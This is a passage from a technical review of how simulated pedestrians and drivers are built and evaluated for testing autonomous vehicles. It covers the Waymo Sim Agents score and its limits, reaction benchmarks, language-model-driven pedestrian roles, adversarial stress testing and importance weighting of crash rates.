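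The researchers then put single cars among replayed human traffic. Cars from pure self-play caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes, those with the 30-minute anchor in 0.7%, and a fine-tuned SMART model trained on the full dataset in 1.6%. The gap between anchored self-play and SMART was wider when each model drove every road user in the scene, with collision rates of 0.2% and 6.1%. Although SMART caused more collisions than anchored self-play in both tests, it resembled recorded traffic most closely (0.755, against 0.725 for self-play with the anchor and 0.680 without).

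More human data didn't raise the anchored model's realism score, and Cornelisse and colleagues suspect that the quality of the clone limits it. It may also matter that the half-hour of data comes only from Waymo's recording vehicles, since the ordinary drivers around them may be less careful. Replayed traffic is also a poor substitute for human partners, because it can't show whether the car's actions would confuse or annoy a person.

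Chang and colleagues used a stronger anchor, a fine-tuned model of the SMART type, and are among the few to report separate results for pedestrians and cyclists. The anchor raised their realism score from 0.65 to 0.73. Without the penalty for departing from the anchor, even the best attempts at simulating pedestrians and cyclists strayed an average of 12.8 metres from the recorded paths, compared with 2.1 metres for the full model. A person walks only about 11 metres in the eight seconds of a test. A good score still leaves out much of what matters about pedestrians, because the benchmark doesn't measure whether they keep to the pavement or use crossings.

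The networks that result are small. Chang and colleagues simulated 212 scenes per second on one graphics processor, against 22.5 with SMART.

### People who follow written instructions

None of these methods makes it easy to specify a particular person, such as a man who runs into the road after his hat. In *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to act out a written role. Their benchmark, SemanticPlan, adds people simulated this way to real nuPlan scenes. Annotators listed about 80 rare situations from their own driving experience and kept the 50 or so that depend on behaviour rather than appearance. In one, a child breaks free from a parent, and in another a courier parks a tricycle and crosses with a parcel. Placing the situations in different streets produced more than 230 scenarios.

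Every two seconds, the language model (Qwen3.6-27B) receives the person's role, a text summary and a picture of the surroundings, the earlier exchanges, and the result of the last action. It replies with a direction and a walking speed of up to 4 metres per second. It can also have the person pick up an object, get into a vehicle, or gesture or make a short remark to people nearby.

For simulated pedestrians, the language model chooses a direction and speed, which a smaller network, trained on about 1.4 million recorded pedestrian movements, turns into two seconds of walking. For simulated drivers, it gives commands such as "change lane", and conventional software carries them out, with the IDM still setting the speed. This division is necessary because the cars scored only 0.285 out of 1 for avoiding collisions when the language model drew their paths itself, compared with 0.905 when it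 gave commands.

Language gives simulated people a purpose, which leads to sequences of actions that penalties or probabilities would not easily produce. It also lets them respond to meaning, so a crowd dancing in the road can make way when it hears a horn, while a police officer directing traffic should not have to. In ten types of scenario where software could check the outcome, the simulated people did what their roles required in 89% of cases, compared with 65% with a smaller language model.

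These simulated people are slow to react, though, because they make a decision only every two seconds. A car at 9 metres per second travels 18 metres in that time, so a pedestrian who has just chosen to cross can't step back when she sees that it isn't braking.

In half of the benchmark, the simulated pedestrians don't react to the tested car. A full evaluation with live simulation took 15.1 hours on eight graphics processors, so Gu and colleagues saved three runs of each collision-prone scenario and replayed them to every planner, which took 1.5 hours. These pedestrians show richer behaviour than recorded ones, but the planner is still tested against a log replay. The best of eight planners, PDM-Hybrid, scored 0.65 out of 1 on these scenarios, and the IDM planner scored 0.41. The planners may have lost some points because the pedestrians couldn't react to them.

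The other scenarios, where the right response depends on understanding the scene, do run live. Gu and colleagues tested only versions of the IDM planner on them. The planner scored 0.35 alone and 0.39 with a language model's suggestions on lane changes and honking. When the model could also command a stop, the car stayed out of forbidden areas much more often but made so little progress that its score fell to 0.31.

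There is little evidence that these people behave like humans, only a comparison of their movement with that of pedestrians in the nuPlan recordings. Average acceleration was close (2.90 against 2.96 m/s²), and so was the amount of turning. But the smaller network learned from nuPlan pedestrians, so this mostly shows that it copied their gait. It may even have copied measurement errors, since someone who walks at about 1 m/s can hardly keep accelerating at 3 m/s². The language model chooses the speed, which matched poorly, averaging 2.04 m/s against 0.97 m/s in the recordings. Roles that involve running could explain some of the difference.

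Gu and colleagues didn't compare any of the simulated people's decisions with those of real people. The annotators rewrote each role until the behaviour looked right to them, so a simulated drunk person staggers into the road the way the annotators imagine one would. Checking this against recordings would be difficult because such encounters are rare in driving data, which is the reason for simulating them.

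## Does matching recorded behaviour make a simulated person react correctly?

Developers usually judge a learned model of a pedestrian or driver by how closely it resembles the people in recordings. But those people were responding to the vehicles around them, and a driverless car in a simulation will often behave differently from those vehicles. A close match is therefore good evidence that the model is realistic in ordinary traffic, but much weaker evidence that it will respond realistically to the system under test.

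### Three meanings of realism

Researchers use "realistic" in at least three senses, and a model can be realistic in one without the others.

Distributional realism means that simulated behaviour statistically matches recorded behaviour. For example, simulated pedestrians would walk at the same range of speeds as real ones and keep similar distances from cars.

Counterfactual validity means that simulated people respond as real people would to actions that don't appear in the recordings. For example, if every recorded driver slowed for pedestrians but the driverless car doesn't, simulated pedestrians should wait, hurry or step back about as often as real ones would.

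Causal realism means that a simulated person acts for the same reasons as a real one. *AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) gives the example of a driver who slows near a blind junction. Most models learn from boxes that mark the road users and lines that mark the road, so their input doesn't include the building that blocks the driver's view. A model might still learn to slow down at junctions of that shape. If a tester removed the building, the simulated driver would still slow down, while a real driver might not. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues added laser-scanner data to their model's input, and report that collision rates fell by 36% in partially observed scenes.

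Log replay reproduces recorded behaviour exactly, but the simulated people can't react when the vehicle does something different from the recording. In *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) scored a "logged oracle" that copies the recorded movements. It got 0.722 out of 1, compared with 0.645 for the best real entry, and came first on all nine features they measured. But a replayed pedestrian will walk into the side of a car that stops across her path.

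Rule-based drivers generally react to other traffic but match recorded behaviour less closely than learned models do. For example, *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports that SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator whose drivers respond to one another, scored 0.653 under the challenge's 2024 rules, well below the best learned models.

A simulated person can also react plausibly for the wrong reason. An IDM driver, for example, brakes for a merging car only because the gap in an equation has changed. Causal realism matters to testers mainly because a model that gets the causes right is more likely to stay accurate when the situation changes.

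### How the Sim Agents score works

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge has become the standard measure of distributional realism in traffic. There is no formal contest in 2026, but according to Waymo's *Challenges* page the leaderboard is still open. The score takes four steps:

1. The model receives a map and one second of recorded movement, and simulates the next eight seconds 32 times. It moves every vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist in the scene, including the car that made the recording.
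2. The scoring software measures nine features of the simulated movement. Four describe motion: speed, acceleration, rate of turning and how quickly that rate changes. Three describe interaction: distance to the nearest road user, time to collision, and whether there was a collision. The other two are distance to the edge of the road and whether the road user left it.
3. For each road user and feature, the software sorts the simulated values into a histogram and works out how likely the recorded values are according to that histogram.
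4. It takes a weighted average of these likelihoods, then averages over all the scenes.

The 2025 rules add a tenth feature, running a red light, as Waymo's *Sim Agents* page explains.

Suppose a recorded pedestrian stood at the kerb for four seconds and then walked for four. At ten measurements a second, that makes 40 standing values and 40 walking ones. The 32 simulated futures contain 2,560 values, of which, say, 25% are standing, 70% walking and 5% running. The likelihood for speed is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the 80 recorded values:

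(0.25⁴⁰ × 0.70⁴⁰)^(1/80) = √(0.25 × 0.70) ≈ 0.42

If the real pedestrian had run instead of walking, the likelihood would be √(0.25 × 0.05), or about 0.11, because the model rarely makes the simulated pedestrian run.

A model that copied her exactly in all 32 futures would have half its values in each of the two categories and would score √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. This is why even the logged oracle scores well below 1.

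A model whose pedestrian walked for the first four seconds and then stood still would also get 0.5, because the histogram doesn't record the order of events. That pedestrian might step out in front of the car the real pedestrian was waiting for. The speed feature can't detect this mistake, though the distance and collision features might.

Half the score depends on two yes-or-no events, collisions and leaving the road, which count for 25% each, as Cornelisse points out in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*. The component scores in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) are consistent with weights of 10% each for time to collision and distance to the nearest road user, and 5% each for the other six features.

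The highest published score appears to be 0.7867, reported by Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026) in *RLFTSim*. They trained SMART further by reinforcement learning, using the Sim Agents score as the reward. But they counted the red-light feature as 1 for every model they compared, which raises the scores slightly. For example, another fine-tuned version of SMART scores 0.7856 in their table but 0.7846 in the 2025 results listed by *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling* (2026). Subtracting a similar 0.001 from the highest score would lower it to about 0.786, roughly equal to the 0.7858 that the R1-style paper reports for its own version of SMART.

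The best models now have very similar scores. The 2025 entries in that list all score between 0.773 and 0.785, and ordinary SMART scores 0.7814. For comparison, *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports a score of 0.3985 for road users who keep a constant speed and direction.

### Why a high score doesn't guarantee good reactions

The biggest limitation for testing is that one network controls both the car a company would want to test and everyone around it. The simulated people therefore never have to react to a car that moves in ways the network didn't plan. The rules require entrants to keep the two parts separable, so a company could in principle plug in its own planner, but the score doesn't measure what would happen if it did. Montali and colleagues suggested testing entries with an outside planner as a further step.

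Some ways of raising the score can make reactions worse. One of Montali and colleagues' baselines scored 0.575 when it planned new movements twice a second, but only 0.338 when it did so ten times a second, probably because small errors build up faster when a model makes more decisions. Planning less often slows this build-up but delays the simulated driver's reactions.

Entrants can also discard simulated futures that contain collisions. Montali and colleagues warn that some of those collisions may be the tested car's fault, so removing them would make the car look safer than it is.

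Cornelisse's main objection is that the score penalises good driving. She took the recorded paths from 5,000 scenes and marked every road user as never colliding or leaving the road. These modified data, which represent human driving without mistakes, scored only 0.72 and would have ranked 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard. The score was low because 4.2% of the recorded paths in her sample contain a collision and 16.3% leave the road. She considers the collisions almost certainly labelling errors, so a model gains points by reproducing errors in the data.

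She also found that the number of collisions within one simulated future has almost no effect on the score. Adding a single collision to each of 32 otherwise perfect futures cut the score from 0.82 to 0.57, while adding one at every time step of a single future barely changed it.

Other measures of resemblance have similar problems. When Pourkeshavarz and colleagues compared models on nuPlan, Nexus matched recorded accelerations more closely than GUMP, but its road users collided more often. *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling* notes that in simulations of about 31 seconds, models that never add new cars can get inflated scores because emptier roads make collisions less likely. Ahmadi and colleagues accept that the leading models may differ so little partly because of flaws in the score, rather than because the simulators are nearly perfect.

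### When the tested car repeats its recording

One simple way to test a model's reactions is to take one car out of its control. In *Beyond Simulation*, Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025) ran three models on 4,393 Waymo scenes in two ways. In one run, the model moved everyone. In the other, the car that had recorded the scene repeated its original path, and the model moved everyone else.

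The model can fail even in a test that ought to be easy, where the car does exactly what it did on the real street and the recording shows how the people around it responded. In one scene, the recorded car stops when the light turns yellow, and the simulated car behind drives into it. When the model controlled both cars, it had sent the front one through the junction, so the car behind didn't need to brake.

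The researchers called a simulation "confused" if taking away control of the car lowered the scene's Sim Agents score by more than 0.05. At the time, the best model on the leaderboard led TrafficBots, one of the three models they tested, by about that much.

| Model | Sim Agents score | Confused scenes |
|---|---|---|
| TrafficBots | 0.662 | 16.7% |
| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6% |
| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6% |

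GUMP has a higher realism score than TrafficBots, but its reactions were confused more than twice as often. A high realism score therefore doesn't guarantee good reactions, although SMART did best on both measures.

Schofield and colleagues think the difference comes from training. TrafficBots and GUMP were trained in simulations where they controlled every road user, so their driving could depend on other cars cooperating. SMART was trained on recorded situations, in which other cars don't adjust to suit the model. The researchers tested this by retraining TrafficBots with a random 10% of road users following their recordings. Confused scenes fell from 16.7% to 7.2%, but the realism score hardly changed (from 0.662 to 0.655), so a developer who looked only at that score would have seen no reason to make the change.

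The challenge scores only some of the road users in each scene, and may leave out those who influenced the recorded car. When Schofield and colleagues scored those people instead, taking away control of the car changed TrafficBots' results by 68% more than it did with the challenge's selection. These people matter most in a test because the planner has to deal with them.

### When the tested car leaves its recorded path

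SMART achieved its near-perfect result in a test where the car followed its recorded path. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) made the car depart from its recording. For each nuPlan scene, a planner generated 16 alternative paths for the car. Software removed paths that were physically impossible, left the road, stayed too close to the recording or hardly affected anyone, and people checked the rest by hand.

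This left 2,636 scenarios of eight seconds each. The car changes its speed in 937 of them, moves sideways (for example, into another lane) in 900, and takes a different direction in 799. When the surrounding road users repeated their recorded movements, at least one collided with the car in 83% of scenarios, so most scenarios can't end safely unless someone reacts.

The researchers then tested six learned models in two ways. In the joint test, the model moved everyone, including the car, as in the Sim Agents challenge. In the reaction test, the model moved everyone except the car, which followed its new path whatever happened. CTG and VBD are diffusion models, and MTR is a network designed to predict movement. CATK is SMART after closed-loop fine-tuning, and TrajTok is a similar model with a different vocabulary of motions.

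In the table, the distance is the average gap between simulated and recorded positions in the joint test. The collision figures are the number of simulated vehicles per scenario that hit the car and were at fault. The last column is the number of vehicles that came within half a second of hitting it, including those that did.

| Model | Distance from recording | Collisions, joint test | Collisions, reaction test | Close calls, reaction test |
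|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | – | – | 0.983 | 1.538 |
| CTG | 1.94 m | 0.253 | 0.620 | 0.948 |
| MTR | 2.55 m | 0.078 | 0.146 | 0.582 |
| VBD | 1.16 m | 0.082 | 0.228 | 0.471 |
| SMART | 0.80 m | 0.013 | 0.142 | 0.398 |
| CATK | 0.80 m | 0.010 | 0.143 | 0.403 |
| TrajTok | 0.83 m | 0.010 | 0.141 | 0.417 |

All the models react to some extent. SMART's collision figure is about 86% lower than log replay's but still 11 times as high as in the joint test, at roughly one collision in every seven scenarios. In one scenario, the car joins a main road earlier than it did in the recording. The CATK driver behind it brakes too little and hits it. The CTG driver hardly changes course and also hits it. The TrajTok driver slows down in time.

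Zhang, Peng and colleagues conclude that more realistic models don't necessarily react better. Their best evidence is that MTR resembled the recordings less than CTG did but had less than a quarter as many collisions in the reaction test. They also point out that CATK was more realistic than SMART but reacted slightly worse, though that difference is only about two collisions over 2,636 scenarios, which is too small to mean anything.

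The table also shows a fair amount of agreement between the two qualities. The three models closest to the recordings also had the fewest collisions and close calls in the reaction test. Resemblance to recordings seems reasonable for rejecting poor models but bad for choosing among good ones. The study measured realism by distance from the recording and a motion score, not by the full Sim Agents score.

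The models generally reacted better when they replanned their movements more than once a second, because they received information about the car's movements sooner. In earlier research on the Sim Agents challenge, by contrast, the models with the best realism scores replanned less than once every two seconds. A developer may therefore have to choose between settings that score well on the leaderboard and settings that work well for testing a planner.

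### Avoiding a collision is not proof of a human response

The reaction test is also weak because it counts collisions, close calls, wrong-way driving and physically impossible movement, but never compares simulated reactions with human ones. A simulated driver who noticed every surprise immediately and always braked in time would score very well, despite being less like a human than one who sometimes braked too late.

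An especially easy way for a model to do well is to bring all traffic gently to a halt, because the benchmark does not count collisions in which the simulated vehicle has stopped, and none of its measures rewards progress. Montali and colleagues rejected collision rates as a measure of realism because road users who never move can bring the rate down to zero. Like IDM drivers, such road users could hide a planner's mistakes.

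Some of the reactions may be physically impossible as well as unlike a human's. SMART and CATK vehicles exceeded the benchmark's acceleration limit of 6 m/s² in about 10% of time steps, compared with 0.16% for recorded vehicles. Some of these violations may be small jumps where one half-second motion joins the next, rather than emergency braking. Either way, an engineer can't assume that a real car could have avoided the collisions that the simulated cars avoided.

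The tested car in ReactSim-Bench also does not react. It follows its new path even if a simulated driver refuses to give way, whereas a real planner would probably brake. This keeps the comparison between models fair but leaves out the negotiation in which each side responds to the other.

The benchmark measures reactions to the car only for simulated vehicles. The models also move pedestrians and cyclists, but the collision and close-call figures exclude them. A model could therefore get an excellent result even if its pedestrians walk straight into the car.

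Schofield and colleagues' test avoids some of these problems because its car repeats a real drive, and the recording shows how people responded. But their method works only while the car follows the recording, because there is no human response to compare with once it does something new.

### What recordings leave out

That gap is part of a general problem with recordings. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, researchers only record one future for each situation. If a driver slowed and a pedestrian crossed, no recording shows what the pedestrian would have done if the driver had kept going.

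When drivers decide whether to slow down, they respond to things about the pedestrian that may also affect what she does next. Other encounters, in which drivers kept going, therefore may not show what this pedestrian would have done if her driver had kept going too.

Suppose half of all pedestrians are determined and half are hesitant. Drivers give way to 80% of the determined ones and 20% of the hesitant ones. When a car does give way, 90% of determined pedestrians cross in front of it, but only 40% of hesitant ones do (all these numbers are invented). Out of 100 pedestrians of each kind, drivers give way to 80 determined and 20 hesitant ones, so the recordings show this share crossing in front of cars that gave way:

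(80 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.4) / 100 = 80%

Now a driverless car gives way to everyone. The share who cross in front of it will be:

(100 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.4) / 200 = 65%

A model that learned the 80% figure would match the recordings perfectly but be wrong by 15 percentage points about the new car. The simulation would underestimate how long the car would wait on a real street for people who don't move.

More recordings of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would show 80% again. Recordings that included posture and gaze might help, because a model could learn from them to tell determined pedestrians from hesitant ones and predict each group correctly. Most models receive only positions, headings and sizes, which may not be enough to tell the two groups apart.

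Even perfect data about pedestrians would leave out some situations, such as a driverless car behaving in a way that no recorded driver did. A model has to extrapolate how people would respond in those situations from other ones, and the recordings can't show whether its predictions are right.

These questions come up in ordinary development work. In its announcement of the Waymo World Model, Waymo (2026) describes using simulation to check whether its car could safely have driven more confidently instead of yielding. The answer depends partly on how the other road user would have reacted, which the original drive can't show.

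Rahmani and colleagues list counterfactual validity among the requirements that earlier surveys of traffic simulation didn't fully address.

### What experiments with real people could add

An experimenter can avoid the problem of determined and hesitant pedestrians by choosing the vehicle's actions at random. Both kinds of pedestrian are then equally likely to meet each action, so a difference in behaviour between actions is evidence of the action's effect. Del Re and colleagues did this on a small scale by randomly omitting their robot tram's warning, so the difference in how often people stopped is some evidence that the warning worked.

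The same method could provide the human comparison that ReactSim-Bench lacks. Researchers could put volunteers in a driving simulator on a main road and have another car join the road, early in half the runs and at the normal time in the rest. They would record how many volunteers brake, how soon and how hard, and how many hold their speed or change lanes. Then they could run the same encounters with simulated drivers and compare the responses. A simulated driver would score higher for braking late as often as people do and lower for always giving way.

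Such an experiment would need a few hundred encounters for each action. If about 20% of drivers refuse to make room, estimating that share to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes

1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.05² ≈ 246

independent encounters. Ten different actions by the car would require about 2,500. The Leeds researchers have already run experiments on a similar scale. Repeated encounters with the same volunteers are not independent, though, so the true requirement would be higher.

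Laboratory volunteers know that they can't get hurt, which may make them bolder than they would be on a street. A robotaxi company could avoid this by randomly varying small, harmless choices on real roads, such as whether its cars stop two or four metres before a crossing, and recording how pedestrians respond. Because testers can't deliberately endanger people in either setting, experiments can check how simulated people respond to mild surprises, but for a near miss testers still have to rely on the model being right about why people act as they do.

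## Should simulated people be made to cause danger?

Most real crossings are uneventful, so a simulation with realistic pedestrians will mostly show cars and people avoiding each other. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) presents a simulated pedestrian that reproduces ten documented habits of people crossing roads. This pedestrian collides with cars less often than the CARLA simulator's less realistic built-in one, so it gives testers fewer dangerous encounters to learn from.

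The same problem arises with simulated drivers. For *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a paper in the journal *Nature*, the researchers simulated an automated car in ordinary traffic on a two-lane highway. It crashed in about 1.58 of every 10 million tests, each 400 metres long. The number of tests that a tester needs to estimate such a small probability is roughly

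n = z² / (p × h²)

Here p is the probability of a crash, h is the acceptable relative error, and z is 1.645 for 90% confidence. For an error of 30%, n is 1.645² / (1.58 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.3²), or about 190 million tests, of which about 30 would contain a crash.

A tester can learn more from each run by using adversarial people, which are simulated people chosen or trained to create difficult or dangerous encounters. They are good at revealing how a car can fail, but estimating how often it would fail on a real street also requires information about real people.

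### Test agents with beliefs and goals

One early way of directing simulated people came from robotics and uses the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which the philosopher Michael Bratman proposed to describe human reasoning. A BDI agent's beliefs are what it takes to be true, for example, that a robot is holding out a table leg. Its desires are its goals, such as getting four table legs, and its intentions are the plans it is carrying out. The agent repeatedly picks a plan from a library, choosing one whose conditions fit its current beliefs and goals. When a belief changes, it may drop one plan and start another.

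Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder (2016), in *Intelligent Agent-Based Stimulation for Testing Robotic Software in Human-Robot Interactions*, used belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents to test a robot that helps a person assemble a table. The person asks for a leg, and the robot fetches it and holds it out. It should let go only if its sensors detect that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling. Random commands rarely test this decision, because most sequences of them never lead to the robot holding out a leg.

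The tester directs the simulated co-worker by choosing his beliefs, including how many legs to request and whether he gets bored. The 38 possible beliefs give 2³⁸ (about 275 billion) combinations. The researchers chose some combinations by hand and some at random. They also used reinforcement learning, which took about three hours to find combinations that exercised as many of the agents' plans as possible.

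One requirement was that the robot release the leg when the person is ready. Random commands tested this in 1 of 100 runs, and randomly chosen beliefs in 7 of 100. Beliefs chosen by reinforcement learning tested it in 24 of 134 runs, and beliefs chosen by hand in 91 of 138. One of the hand-chosen tests revealed a fault in which the robot took too long to let go.

Goals helped the simulated co-worker reach the late stages of a cooperative task, but random commands were better at exposing a crushing hazard. The robot must not close its hand when the person's hand is too close, and random commands exposed a violation of this requirement in 20% of runs, compared with 8% to 10% for the three kinds of BDI test.

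The BDI agents also ran before the robot's software, rather than alongside it. They worked in a simplified model of the task and produced a sequence of actions for the simulated co-worker to perform. The co-worker could wait for a signal from the robot but was otherwise close to a scripted person. Araiza-Illan and colleagues planned to put the agents into the live simulation later.

### Pedestrians who wait for the car

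Chance and colleagues, who included two of the researchers from the robot study, applied the idea to a street. A car drove along a 99-metre road with 1 to 20 pedestrians on the pavements. They counted a test as useful if a pedestrian entered the part of the car's path 1.33 to 2.33 seconds ahead, where a collision is still avoidable. They ran 1,000 tests for each kind and number of pedestrians. The table gives the results for three pedestrians.

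| Pedestrians' behaviour | Useful tests | Computing time for pedestrians | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move at random | 42.7% | 0.09 s | 23 |
| Walk along the pavement, cross at a random moment | 56.0% | 0.08 s | 82 |
| Walk along the pavement, cross when the car is near | 85.5% | 0.37 s | 86 |
| As above, but only the closest one crosses | 71.7% | 0.49 s | 235 |

Pedestrians who crossed when the car was near needed 1.2 runs on average to produce one useful test, about half the 2.3 runs that random pedestrians needed. The two kinds of pedestrian that responded to the car took about four to five times as much computing time as random ones, but this would matter little in a detailed simulator. If each run took a minute, using pedestrians who cross when the car is near would save over a minute per useful test and add about 0.3 seconds of computing per run.

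Most of the gain seems to come from timing. The code for pedestrians who crossed at a random moment differs by only four lines from the code for those who crossed when the car was near. The most elaborate kind did worse than the simpler one because only one pedestrian per test got a chance to cross. Random pedestrians also caught up as their number grew, because the road filled with people. The study is good evidence for making pedestrians respond to the car's position, but weak evidence that they need beliefs and desires to do so.

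The car in these tests drives straight ahead at constant speed without reacting, and the test ends as soon as a pedestrian enters the critical zone. A real planner might slow down when it detects people near the kerb, so the same pedestrians might produce fewer useful tests. In counting useful tests, Chance and colleagues deliberately ignored whether the car would have avoided the pedestrian, so the 85.5% measures how often the car had an opportunity to fail, not how often it failed.

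They measure natural behaviour with a scoring rule they wrote themselves. A pedestrian loses one point for every time step and another five for each step spent in the road, but gains 100 for entering the critical zone. A pedestrian gets the highest possible score, 94, by starting right beside that zone and stepping straight into it, so a high score is poor evidence of natural behaviour.

Franco-Vivo (2025), in *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, used a similar road and added a pedestrian that plans ahead. It tries to minimise

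w₁ × (distance from the car) + w₂ × (time in the road) + w₃ × (changes of direction)

with the distance added up over the whole encounter. The first term draws the pedestrian towards the car, while the other two discourage loitering and zigzagging. A tester can adjust the weights to get more danger or more plausible movement. But a pedestrian who crosses briskly in a straight line can still be unrealistic, for example by always choosing the worst moment. Franco-Vivo also found that when there were few pedestrians, the more sophisticated kinds covered fewer different situations, because their tests ended sooner.

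### Pedestrians trained to collide

A tester can also train simulated pedestrians to cause collisions. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, had one or two pedestrians approach a crosswalk in front of a car that drove according to a modified IDM. Learning software controlled both the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors. It received these rewards:

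- 0 for a collision
- −log(1 + M) for each time step before that
- −10,000 − 1,000 × (distance between car and pedestrian) if the run ended without a collision

M measures how unusual the movements and sensor errors are. The large penalty pushes the software to find a collision, and the small one steers it towards collisions that need little unusual behaviour. The method comes from aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) describes using it to find likely near-collisions in a prototype system that keeps aircraft apart.

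The simulated pedestrians exposed a weakness in the car. It ignored anyone who wasn't yet in the road, so a person moving quickly from the kerb could get in front of it before it braked. Koren and colleagues already knew the car was unsafe and wanted to show that the search could make it fail.

Koren and colleagues defined unusual behaviour very simply. In their model, a typical pedestrian kept walking at the same speed and in the same direction, with small random changes, wherever the car was. Stopping for a car therefore counted as more unusual than walking steadily into its path. They acknowledge that real behaviour could also depend on the car's position and the pedestrian's attention, and leave a more realistic model to future work.

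Searches like this also tend to find collisions that no car could prevent. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, give the example of a pedestrian who walks into a stopped car. They changed the reward so that a collision counted only if the car had behaved improperly for more than a chosen share of the run. They judged this by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for safe distances and proper braking.

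Under the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. In one example, it slowed down and the pedestrian walked into its side. Under the new reward, the car behaved improperly in every collision, usually for more than a quarter of the run. In one of these, sensor errors caused it to drive into a pedestrian without stopping. The second example is far more useful to an engineer. But whether the car's behaviour counts as improper depends on the settings for reaction time and braking, which Corso and colleagues advise industrial users to choose carefully.

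Other adversarial pedestrians follow hand-written rules, such as the jaywalker that Wang and colleagues used when tuning a car's brakes. *Generative Pedestrian Behavior Modeling for Autonomous Vehicle Testing in Urban Roads* (Muktadir, 2024) describes how this jaywalker switches between six states, including waiting, crossing, frozen and survival.

### Does anyone behave like this?

The main objection to adversarial pedestrians is that they test a car against behaviour that real people don't show. Wang and colleagues cite a "suicidal pedestrian" that its developers trained to collide with cars, and warn that tuning a planner on such pedestrians may make it too cautious.

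The objection is reasonable for a pedestrian who chases a car, but some behaviour that looks exaggerated is real. Muktadir collected examples from videos. In one, someone sprints through traffic to catch a bus. In another, a person talking to a taxi driver doesn't notice an approaching vehicle until it is very close, then jumps out of the way. In a third, an adult pulling two children across a road on a sled doesn't notice when they fall off in the middle. These videos show that people do such things, but striking videos are a poor guide to how common the behaviour is.

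In a stress test, the dangerous behaviour of simulated people only needs to be possible. Lee explains that the purpose of such a test is to find out whether a failure can occur and which failures are most likely. If a car hits a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van, an engineer can fix the fault without knowing how often people do that, but does need to know that a person could move that way and that the car could have avoided the collision. The number of collisions in a stress test is a bad measure of risk, though, because software that searches for collisions may find many even with a good car.

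There is some evidence that failures found this way also happen to real vehicles. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) recreated two generated scenarios on a closed road, 15 times each. The vehicle reacted too late in 11 of the 15 tests with a pedestrian emerging from a hidden position, and failed to change course in 9 of the 15 tests with an accelerating scooter. But Waymo's cars regularly meet pedestrians emerging from hidden positions, so the pedestrian result offers little support for testing with stranger scenarios.

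Basing adversarial behaviour on real crashes can also keep it plausible. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes CrashSim, which looks up similar cases in crash records. Emergency responses made up 32% of behaviour in real crashes, 22% in CrashSim's crashes, and 12% when the researchers removed the crash records. The records helped, but the simulated crashes still contained too few attempts to avoid the collision. The method in *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) also uses crash data. In 1,000 simulations that started from recorded highway situations, it caused far more collisions than a baseline method, which had collision rates of 1.7% to 4.5%.

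Dangerous behaviour, even when plausible, is only part of what a car has to handle. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, cite a study in which over 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A test programme that included only pedestrians dashing into the road could easily miss the faults behind those crashes.

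### Correcting for the extra danger

A tester who wants to know how often a car would crash can still use dangerous people, and correct for them afterwards. This is importance weighting, which statisticians call importance sampling. Each run gets a weight:

weight = probability of the run in real traffic / probability of the run in the simulation

The estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights of all runs that ended in a crash, divided by the total number of runs.

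Suppose a pedestrian makes a sudden dash in 1 of 10,000 real crossings, and the tester makes this happen in 1 of 10 simulated ones. Each run with a dash then has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001. If 10,000 runs give 20 collisions, all in dashes, the raw collision rate is 0.2%. The corrected rate is

20 × 0.001 / 10,000 = 0.000002

or 2 per million crossings. If dashes were as rare in the simulation as on the street, the tester would need about 10 million runs to get 20 such collisions.

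The corrected rate depends on how common dashes are in real traffic. If they occur in 1 of 1,000 real crossings, ten times as often as the tester assumed, each weight is 0.01 and the estimated risk is 20 per million. The simulated collisions are the same in both cases, so running the simulation for longer can't show which estimate is right.

The figure of 2 per million also includes only the risk from dashes. About 9,000 of the runs had no dash, and each has a weight of 0.9999 / 0.9, or about 1.11. A single collision among them would have added 111 per million to the estimate, over 50 times as much as all 20 dash collisions. With no collisions in 9,000 runs, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the rate in ordinary crossings is below about 333 per million. Adding dashes greatly improves the estimate of the risk from dashes, but ordinary crossings still need a very large number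 of runs.

Weighting also can't make up for behaviour that the simulation leaves out. Feng and colleagues state that an estimate is unbiased only if everything that could lead to a crash in real traffic has some chance of happening in the simulation. If real pedestrians sometimes turn back halfway across the road but simulated ones never do, the estimate will omit the resulting crashes whatever the weights are.

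### Weighting whole streams of traffic

In the example of the dash, one event determines the weight. In simulated traffic, every driver makes a new choice many times a second, and the weight of a run is the product of the ratios for all those choices:

weight = Π P(u|s) / q(u|s)

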